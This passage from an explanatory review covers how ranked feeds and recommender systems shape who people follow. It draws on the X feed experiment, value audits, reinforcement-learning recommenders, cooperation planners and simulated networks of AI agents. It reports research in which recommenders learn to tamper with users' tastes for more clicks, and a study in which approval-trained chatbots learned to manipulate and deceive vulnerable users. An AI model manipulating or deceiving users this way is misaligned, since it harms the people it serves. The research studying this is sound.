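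Gauthier and colleagues recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey form the main sample. About 85% of them said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

About three-quarters of the participants already used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the study contains two experiments. The first covers the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed and compares those who switched to the ranked feed with those who didn't. The second covers the 3,759 people who began on the ranked feed and compares those who switched it off with those who kept it.

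Switching ranking on made a difference:

| People who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

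People who switched to the ranked feed also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, a modest shift that would move someone in the middle past about 5% of the other participants. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably. Party loyalty did not change, nor did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

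Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The second experiment had three times as many people as the first, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect. Engagement fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance.

### What the ranked feed added and removed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to classify the posts, about 268,000 from each kind of feed.

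| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest change is the drop in posts from news outlets. Outlets that users had chosen to follow supplied over a quarter of the posts in the chronological feed but only about a ninth of those in the ranked one. The extra conservative posts appeared in the feeds of both Democrats and other users.

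Ranking also favoured posts that were already popular. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Likes are only a rough measure of how many people saw a post, but a gap this wide suggests that the ranked feed mostly added posts that many people had already seen.

### Whether the new follows lasted

Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to ranking were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% could reflect a true increase of anywhere from half a percentage point to seven points.

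These follows changed what people would see even without ranking. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Anyone who then switched back to the chronological feed would have kept seeing the extra posts until they unfollowed the accounts.

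The evidence that people keep such accounts comes from the other experiment. After seven weeks with ranking switched off, 10.0% of people followed a conservative account, compared with 9.8% of those who stayed on the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that users keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. This is plausible, since Bluesky users also kept nearly all the links they had made through starter packs. But the researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the final survey. They did not switch new users of the ranked feed back to see which accounts they kept, and they could not tell which of the long-term users' follows had come from ranking.

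If the conclusion is right, a temporary change in ranking can have a lasting effect on the follow network. X could restore its old weights in a day, but the links people made in the meantime would remain.

### Why Facebook and Instagram users did not change their views

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, replacing some people's ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

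The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues found that switching ranking off had no effect on attitudes, and switching it off on X had no effect either. A possible explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discovered through ranking, so they still see much of what influenced them. Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving removes those accounts too. For example, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised.

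The effect also depends on the kind of attitude. In the X experiment, even switching ranking on did not change party loyalty or affective polarisation, which are hard to shift in a few weeks. Views of a current event, such as an ongoing investigation, can change more easily.

Other explanations remain possible. X's ranking favoured conservative posts, and a platform with different content or a different owner might have other effects. The people who switched ranking on had also once chosen the chronological feed over the default, so they may react to posts differently from people who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded traits such as a desire for control. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to switch ranking on for people on other platforms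 too.

The order of posts can affect users even when ranking stays on. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down in X's ranked feed, and this changed participants' affective polarisation.

### Engagement and what users value

A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions serves its users well only if their reactions show what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed 715 users about 19 personal values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's two feeds on the same 19. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked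 feed than posts that matched them. Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

In the news-sharing simulation by Cimini and colleagues, a user who dislikes an item doesn't pass it on. On X, the same user might write an angry reply, and the likelihood of such a reply raises the post's score. The negative weights lower the score only if the user is likely to press a button such as "Not interested". With the August weights, the net effect is a higher score if an angry reply is more than about nine times as likely as that button press.

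This audit measures a mismatch of values, but people may want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares about tradition, for example, may want to know what reformers are planning, and may learn more from their posts than from those of fellow traditionalists. Epstein and colleagues also built a browser extension that reorders a feed according to the values a user states. Epstein warns that such a feed could do little more than echo personal tastes.

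### Assumptions that the evidence contradicts

What people see on X depends on how the feed is ranked as well as on whom they follow, whereas most link-choice models assume that follows determine it. The share of news posts in the ranked feed was less than half of what it would have been in a feed based on follows alone. Ranking also affects long chains of reposts, because a post has to get through the feed of each follower along the chain. If every feed hid half of the posts, only one in eight would get through three links. But the ranking can also show a post to someone who has no link to its author. Neither a ring nor a hub describes such a system well, because much of the information doesn't travel along the links.

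The models also assume that followers choose whom to follow. People on X still do, but the experiment shows that changing the feed changes their choices. Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts by politics and type, not by their position in the network. Their results don't show whether the new accounts were already followed by people the user followed, as most were on Yahoo! Meme, or were accounts the user could never have found by browsing.

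Another assumption is that users' tastes stay fixed, so better matches serve them better. In the experiment, opinions on current events changed measurably in seven weeks, but party loyalty did not. The new accounts a user follows may therefore be a good match partly because the feed that introduced those accounts also changed the user's views. The experiment provides no evidence on whether a liking for chess or jazz can change as quickly.

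Bala and Goyal also assume that people value whatever they receive. The audit by Epstein and colleagues is evidence against this for posts, because users engaged more with posts that clashed with their values. The audit did not cover follows, which take more commitment than replies. The X experiment provides only indirect evidence, because nobody asked participants whether the new accounts they followed were worth their attention. Participants followed more accounts of one political kind and used X more, but reported no significant change in wellbeing.

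### Assumptions that these studies did not test

Bala and Goyal's result depends on users revising their links somewhat independently, but a shared ranking system gives many users a reason to change their links at the same time. When X changes a ranking weight, it can show the same account to a large share of its users on the same day.

Antipov describes comments in X's code indicating that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If Alice presses "Not interested" on one of Hugo's posts, someone with similar habits may become less likely to see Hugo, and therefore to follow him. In the models, Alice's links would influence that person, but her private reactions would not.

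Neither effect appears in the experiment, because Gauthier and colleagues changed the feeds of a few thousand people in a huge network, and nearly everyone the participants followed kept their existing feed. The results therefore show how ranking changes one person's links when the rest of the network stays the same. If everyone switched at once, the people they followed would also see different posts, repost different things and gain different followers. The total effect could be larger or smaller than the effect of switching one person's feed.

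The final assumption is that sources don't adapt. In Bala and Goyal's model, users have the same information to offer however many people follow them. On X, people who want an audience can study the ranking weights and write posts that provoke replies or prompt readers to copy the link. The Knight First Amendment Institute identified this kind of gaming as a risk when Twitter published its formula in 2023. People rushed to work out how many likes a report cancels, which suggests that some are at least trying to understand the rules. But neither the feed experiment nor the values audit measured whether authors changed what they posted, so this objection rests only on their incentive to do so.

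### Where ranking could help

Ranking can find accounts that local rules miss, such as Eva, the well-informed account without followers in the earlier example. Phoenix doesn't need lists of whom people follow, so it could show one of her posts to anyone who seemed likely to respond to it.

The August code also includes a boost for new authors. Antipov describes it as applying to posts that are less than a day old, have fewer than 1,000 views and come from accounts with up to 1,000 followers. The boost is meant to lift such a post to about 15th or 16th place in a feed, though some settings vary between test groups. This gives an account with no followers a real chance to be seen, but not by readers who stop after ten posts. The published settings don't show how many new authors gain an audience this way. In the 2023 data, which came from an earlier system, the ranked feed strongly favoured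 posts with many likes.

Even with the boost, the ranking would not reflect Eva's access, which makes her worth following, because none of the predicted actions measures it. She would benefit only if people reacted to what she posted or passed on.

A ranked feed could also help a network get started. In Bala and Goyal's model, users can get stuck with no links when links are costly. On X, people who follow nobody can still receive posts, which may give them a reason to follow someone. But the feed could also weaken the incentive to follow, since people can get some of an account's best posts without a link. X's 75% rule preserves part of that incentive.

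Finally, ranking can reduce repetition even if users keep the same followees, whereas the efficient sets of Babaei and colleagues would require them to change followees. X removes duplicates, holds back further posts by the same author and separates similar posts. A user can keep a followee who mostly repeats others and still see the occasional post that nobody else has shared. These steps reduce repetition only within the feed. When the ranking predicts whether Alice will follow a new account, it gives the same weight to an account that would bring her new information as to a fifth source of the same news.

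## Recommenders trained for engagement and for group benefit

X's published formula scores each post by how the user is likely to react to it. Engineers can also train a recommender by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards a system for its total score over many steps. The system then chooses posts partly for their effect on later clicks. If posts can change a user's tastes, it can raise its score by making the user easier to please. But researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train a system to suggest links that benefit a whole group.

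### When changing a taste beats serving it

Suppose Lena clicks on 40% of the left-wing posts she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. A recommender shows her two posts and earns a point for each click. Suppose also that right-wing posts annoy her so much that she clicks on 75% of the left-wing posts she sees straight after one.

| Posts shown | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with her original tastes |
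|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right, left | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A recommender that maximises only the next click shows Lena two left-wing posts. One that maximises total clicks starts with the right-wing post, which loses 0.30 clicks now and gains 0.35 later. The last column gives the same posts' scores under Lena's original tastes, and the plan with more clicks scores much worse there.

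A jump from 40% to 75% after one post is unrealistic, but a much smaller change is enough over a longer series. Over 30 posts, starting with a right-wing one gets more clicks in total if it raises Lena's later click rate by just over one percentage point.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on simulated users. It recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Citing research on polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on posts from their own. The recommender had no information about this effect but learned to exploit it. It first showed left-leaning users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and their clicks revealed which way they leaned. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which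 they seldom clicked on, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. Right-leaning users got the reverse. Centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, got posts that suited them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if some of its choices differ from those it would have made after the same training in a world where posts didn't affect users' tastes. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system intends to manipulate anyone.

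The tampering strategy earned little more reward than a crude one that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

### The same goal with a different training method

A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead has no incentive to change a user for later gain. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that a change in training can restore this incentive even if the goal stays the same.

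Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which article a user would click on. Seeing a topic always increased users' interest in it, and users came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. Tastes and the mix of users therefore drifted under any recommender. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran 20 copies of the recommender side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A copy that had made its users more predictable scored better, so it was more likely to be kept.

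With the outer layer, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Recommenders with the outer layer caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. A company that tests several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the best performer does a similar kind of selection by hand.

Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the problem by rotating the copies among separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news simulation.

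### Predicting and penalising shifts in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for such effects before a recommender goes live. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how tastes would change under a new recommender. They penalize the new recommender if people choose things they would not have valued with their initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

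The table shows how much simulated users valued what they chose, according to each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

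Training for long-run engagement raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things that had no value to them when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reversed this effect and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes change, which no company has. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, the penalised long-run recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total across the three measures, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36.

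In all three simulations, the researchers assumed that recommendations change users. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain tastes easier to predict, so that a recommender optimizing for the long run would gain by steering people toward those tastes. The results show that a recommender can learn to exploit such an effect if it exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

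### Evidence from a real platform

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a randomised experiment from 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

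In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, although only 18% of its members received a reminder. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The recommendations also changed. In the weeks after the boost ended, the share of videos about games in the feed was about 4% larger than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was about 2% smaller. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos already watched.

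Luo and colleagues conclude that the boost helped the recommender detect tastes that people already had. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment, so it rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate until the boost. In support, they found that users also watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, as better recommendations would produce.

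However, a week of staying up late may also have created a habit, and usage records can't fully distinguish a new habit from an existing taste. The increase also doesn't show that users were better off, since the campaign was meant to help them sleep. The experiment randomised a temporary boost, not the recommender's goal, so it doesn't test whether training a recommender for long-run engagement changes people.

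Initial tastes are also harder to use as a standard when people may be discovering their tastes rather than changing them. In the theoretical model of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), people learn what they like from what a provider offers them. If Lena has only seen jazz in cooking videos, she can't tell which of the two she enjoys. A penalty based on her initial tastes might keep her from finding out.

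### More realistic simulated users

Newer simulations use language models to play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw recommendations only for action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. This resembles a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but according to the paper it needs further validation on other data. The design of the simulated users also influences how far their tastes can move. For instance, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each user one profile that preserves their earlier preferences and another that changes as they react to recommendations.

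Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' approval, such as a thumbs up. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the chatbots learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The study tested chatbots rather than recommenders, but similar behavior in a recommender would be hard to detect from average satisfaction scores.

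### A planner trained for cooperation

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that was rewarded mainly for how much money a group made. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds of a game for real money. In each round, a player either cooperated, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each of them 0.10, or defected, which cost nothing. After each round, the planner, which saw the whole network and everyone's latest choices, recommended links to make or break. Players could refuse these recommendations.

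McKee and colleagues trained the planner on up to 50 million simulated rounds with bots whose behaviour they had fitted to data from human players. They then compared it with three alternatives on new groups, with 11 to 13 groups for each. About 70% of players cooperated at the start.

| Recommendations | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| None, with fixed links | 42.8% |
| Random | 57.0% |
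| A rule that groups cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

The grouping rule is based on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020). In its experiment, bots with only local knowledge intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The trained planner's large lead over the rule may therefore depend on details of the game or of how McKee and colleagues implemented the rule.

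The planner almost always recommended links between cooperators and advised defectors to drop links with each other. Early in the game it often recommended linking defectors to cooperators, but later it recommended cutting more of these links. Cooperators ended up in a well-connected core, while defectors typically had a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators, so lower earnings from defecting can't explain why people cooperated.

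McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated this strategy, to test whether it would work without the neural network. The rule considered only the round number and the two players' latest choices. It recommended cutting links between cooperators and defectors 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. It worked as well as the trained planner. They used two other rules to test whether having many links was enough. One produced about as many links as the planner but ignored how people had behaved, and the other produced as many as possible. Cooperation fell under both, so the planner's success depended on who linked to whom.

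### Why cooperation differs from spreading information

In McKee and colleagues' game, a cooperator's contribution goes only to direct neighbours, who can't pass it on. Chain length, which distinguishes the ring from the hub in a follow network, therefore doesn't affect what people receive.

A link between two cooperators earns each of them 0.05 per round, so a group in which everyone cooperates does best when everyone is linked. Several of the planner's groups reached that state. In Bala and Goyal's model, by contrast, a link that brings no new information is a waste. A planner that had learned to add links between cooperators would fill a follow network with links that repeat information people already receive.

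The planner also had advantages that no platform has. It saw all 16 players, and the game recorded exactly who had helped whom and what the help was worth. A platform can record that Alice reposted something, but not whether her followers learned anything from it.

### When creators adapt to the recommender

A recommender also affects what people post, because creators want users to see and choose their work. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how much users lose when creators compete. In its model, the platform knows how well each item suits each user and shows each user the K items that suit them best. The user picks one based on its suitability and unpredictable factors such as mood. A creator's reward is the satisfaction of the users who pick their items.

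Suppose the platform shows each user one item. Ten creators compete for 100 sports fans and nine groups of ten people, each group with a different interest. If all ten creators post about sports, each satisfies ten fans. A creator who switched topics would also satisfy ten people, so nobody has a reason to switch. Only 100 people are satisfied, although all 190 would be if each creator covered a different interest.

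Yao and colleagues define the price of anarchy as the best possible total satisfaction divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so 1 is ideal. It is 1.9 in this example, and they prove that it is always below 2, which means users get more than half of the best possible total in any equilibrium. In the long run, this also holds if creators never settle on a topic, as long as they learn from experience well enough that no single fixed choice would have served them noticeably better.

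Longer lists improve the guarantee, because a user with more options can pick whichever suits the moment. If a perfect match is worth 1 and the unpredictable part of a user's satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.64, the guarantee is 50% of the best total for a list of one item, 66% for five and 81% for fifty. In simulations based on film ratings, the loss was about 10% with five creators and 2% with a hundred, when the creators experimented at the best rate. The true losses may be larger, because Yao and colleagues could only approximate the best possible total.

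The guarantee disappears if creators are paid for views instead of satisfaction. Suppose 100 casual users each get 0.01 units of satisfaction from ordinary posts, and ten enthusiasts each get 1 from specialist posts that only Vera can write. Four other creators write ordinary posts. If Vera joins them, she gets a fifth of the casual users, or 20 views, while specialist posts would get her only ten. She therefore writes ordinary posts, and total satisfaction is 1 instead of 11. The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as the value of ordinary posts approaches zero. If Vera were paid for her readers' satisfaction, she would earn 0.2 from ordinary posts and 10 from specialist ones, so she would write specialist posts.

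Earlier models gave less encouraging results. Yao and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz in which the recommender was designed partly to treat creators fairly, and the price of anarchy had no upper limit. On X, angry replies also raise a post's score, so authors compete for a score that only partly reflects satisfaction. Yao and colleagues leave this intermediate case open. Their model also assumes fixed tastes, so creators can't gain by changing what users want.

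### How much the goal decides

McKee and colleagues' planner and Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender both learned by trial and error on simulated people, and both gave some people unrewarding recommendations early on for later gains. The planner recommended links between cooperators and defectors, and the recommender would have shown Lena posts she disliked. The planner's reward included the whole group's earnings, whereas the recommender's included only clicks. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the different rewards.

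Carroll and colleagues ran a cleaner test, since they changed the reward but kept the same users and learning method. The value of users' choices, judged by their initial tastes, rose from about zero to 6.21. In the creator model, paying creators for satisfaction instead of views has a similarly large effect without changing how they learn. Still, Krueger and colleagues kept the goal the same and got more drift just by changing the training, so a company can't judge a recommender by its stated goal alone.

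A good goal is also hard to measure. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) still uses predicted engagement as the reward for training a recommender. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) has a broader aim, but it uses simulated users because feedback from live users is expensive, and the simulated users respond by engaging or dropping out. The sleep campaign shows why such signals are weak, since people who stay up watching videos look like satisfied users.

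Reactions also don't measure a link's benefit to people other than the one who makes it. In the earlier example of a hub with nine spokes, a recommender trained on the hub's reactions would count at most a ninth of the value of the hub's link to a spoke. To count the rest, a platform would have to estimate what the other eight spokes would have missed without the link and how much they would have cared. Even LinkedIn's experiments measured only what new links did for the people who formed them. Measuring the benefit to everyone else would require tracing the effects through those people's contacts and their contacts' contacts.

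## AI agents as followers and as sources

A recommender suggests links and people decide whether to accept them, but a language model can also make that decision. Researchers have had models play users on simulated platforms, tested whom the models choose to link to, and measured networks of AI agents that post and comment on live websites. AI assistants also choose sources when they search the web to answer a question, and one model may do so for millions of people.

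### A simulated platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, all played by the language model GPT-4o mini. Each user's profile, which included age, income, party and interests, was based on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from other accounts.

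In every run, the top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and about 92% of follow links joined users with the same political affiliation. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has equally many and close to 1 if one user has them all, averaged 0.83.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. But most of the five posts shown from other accounts had many reposts, which amounts to a simple ranking by popularity. When the researchers showed the newest posts instead, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51. It would be about 0.21 if users followed one another at random, so the ranking caused roughly half of the excess over that level. Segregation didn't fall, so it doesn't depend on the ranking.

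The researchers tested six changes in all. The first four in the table affected only the five posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Show the newest posts | 56 | More partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Segregation stayed the same |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little effect |
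| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Links within a political group fell to 87%, and partisan users lost most of their advantage |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | Users followed more accounts |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | 192 | Little effect |

Hiding follower counts barely reduced the largest audience, while changing which posts users saw cut it by almost three-quarters. In this simulation, popular accounts therefore seem to have grown mainly because users kept seeing their posts. Removing biographies did not end segregation, probably because posts still revealed users' politics.

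Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but models playing Americans may behave differently from Americans. The simulation also measured audience size and the mixing of political groups, but not whether news reached the people who wanted it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes a more modest use for such simulations, as an inexpensive way to compare ideas before testing them on people.

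### Popularity, similarity and the wording of the prompt

A model may link to a popular account because it is popular or because of something incidental, such as the account's name. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, distinguished between these explanations in an early experiment with GPT-3.5. Agents joined a network one at a time. Each newcomer saw the existing agents listed in random order under random three-character names and had to pick a fixed number of them.

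| | Names stay the same | Names shuffled for each newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Link counts shown | A few agents get almost all the links | Some hubs, as on real social networks |
| Link counts hidden | Hubs form anyway | No hubs, as with random choice |

Hubs formed even when the model was given only the agents' names, because it chose names with certain combinations of characters more often. Shuffling the names spread this bias evenly across the agents. The hubs that still formed after shuffling, when the model was also given link counts, are therefore the best evidence that it tended to choose popular agents.

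Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, compared the effect of popularity on models' choices with the effects of similarity and shared contacts. They gave models profiles from real networks and asked them to choose new contacts from a short list. The table shows some of their estimates, converted into ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, given two otherwise identical candidates, the model was twice as likely to choose the one who scored one standard deviation higher on that trait.

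| Network and model | Popularity | Similarity | Shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| College friends, GPT-4o mini | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| College friends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Company staff, GPT-4o mini | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Company staff, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Among college friends, similarity mattered most to GPT-4o mini, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave all three traits about equal weight. In the company, both models preferred people who were different, because employees tended to choose managers. A model's preference for similar contacts therefore depends on the setting. Trivial similarities can also matter. In a separate test, sharing a favourite colour mattered about as much as sharing a hobby.

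Some prompts nearly determine the result. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the prompt led the model to consider both demographic similarity and how well connected each candidate was. If the resulting network has hubs and clusters of similar agents, the prompt alone may explain them.

Agents given less direction often have a weaker preference for similar peers. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents with no assigned goal contacted almost everyone in the first hours, but after 65 hours most contact was within a few pairs. They showed no preference for agents from their own region and only a weak one for similar personalities. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that, compared with humans, models chose peers whose beliefs were slightly further from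 their own.

Agents on the live platform Chirper.ai did favour similar accounts. The platform resembles X, but all its accounts are AI agents. People write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs the agent (*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, 2026). According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), these agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents. The study measured similarity when the link formed, so the result isn't due to agents growing alike afterwards. But the agents may have seen more posts from similar agents before choosing whom to follow.

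### When models can see what others chose

Popular items often appear at the top of a list, so a preference for popularity is easy to confuse with a preference for whatever comes first. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, separated these effects using songs instead of accounts. Agents running on 13 models saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about others' choices, some saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and some saw these counts with the songs sorted by popularity.

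Counts alone caused herding. They moved the models' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent choices as download counts moved people's choices in a 2006 experiment with real music. Sorting the list strengthened the effect in 12 of the 13 models. Position alone had little effect on most models, which chose about equally from all parts of an unsorted list.

In 15 of the 16 human groups in the earlier experiment, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than early ones did. The models showed no consistent improvement. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs while the models read lyrics, and each group of agents ran on a single model.

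Models that scored higher on general benchmarks herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were sorted by popularity. This seems to conflict with Papachristou and Yuan, who found that newer models were more likely to link to the best-connected agent. Capable models may rely on popularity mainly when they have little else to judge by. Papachristou and Yuan's agents knew only who was linked to whom, whereas Hashemi and colleagues' agents had musical tastes and could read the lyrics.

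A preference for well-connected agents can help or harm a group, depending on which agents become well connected. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents choose their collaborators and found that weaker models sometimes became the most central. Strengthening the preference improved the group's performance when stronger models were central, and weakening it helped when weaker models were. Human groups likewise gain from a dominant source only if it is much better informed than everyone else.

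### Moltbook: measurements of deployed agents

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and that Meta later acquired. The archive used in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) covers 179,062 agents and 3.1 million posts up to 6 May. Agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program on their owner's computer. By default, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it: it checks the feed and may comment on a post or write its own (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

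*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that followers are concentrated on a small minority of agents, but it uses a sample of only 3,050 posts and doesn't give the top agents' share of followers. In this sample, follower counts had a correlation of 0.43 with karma, Moltbook's reputation score. Ting and colleagues interpret this as agents following those with a good record, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 in a much larger dataset. Karma is also a doubtful sign of a good record, because the five agents with the most karma had written an average of only ten posts each.

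Attention is concentrated too. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement. The 1% of agents that were most often on the shortest routes between others held 46% of such positions. These figures describe interactions, and follow links may not show the same pattern.

Agents on Moltbook rarely comment back on each other's posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that when one agent had commented on another's post, the second had commented on a post by the first only 1.1% of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the figure at 3.3% over a longer period. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives 19.7%, but it counts replies to any of an agent's content. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures how often people follow each other back. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026)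 makes a closer comparison, between comment networks, and finds substantially more two-way exchange on Reddit than on Moltbook. None of these figures measures how often Moltbook agents follow each other back.

The checklist may explain much of this behaviour. Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the agents largely ignored this until it became an explicit step. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The same models might have reciprocated much more if the checklist had included a step for answering comments. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of how agents behave under one set of instructions than of whom they would choose to follow.

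The agents also brought in little outside information. More than 80% of the links they shared led to Moltbook's own pages. Even a network that quickly spread every post to every agent would be of limited use if the agents had so little news to pass on.

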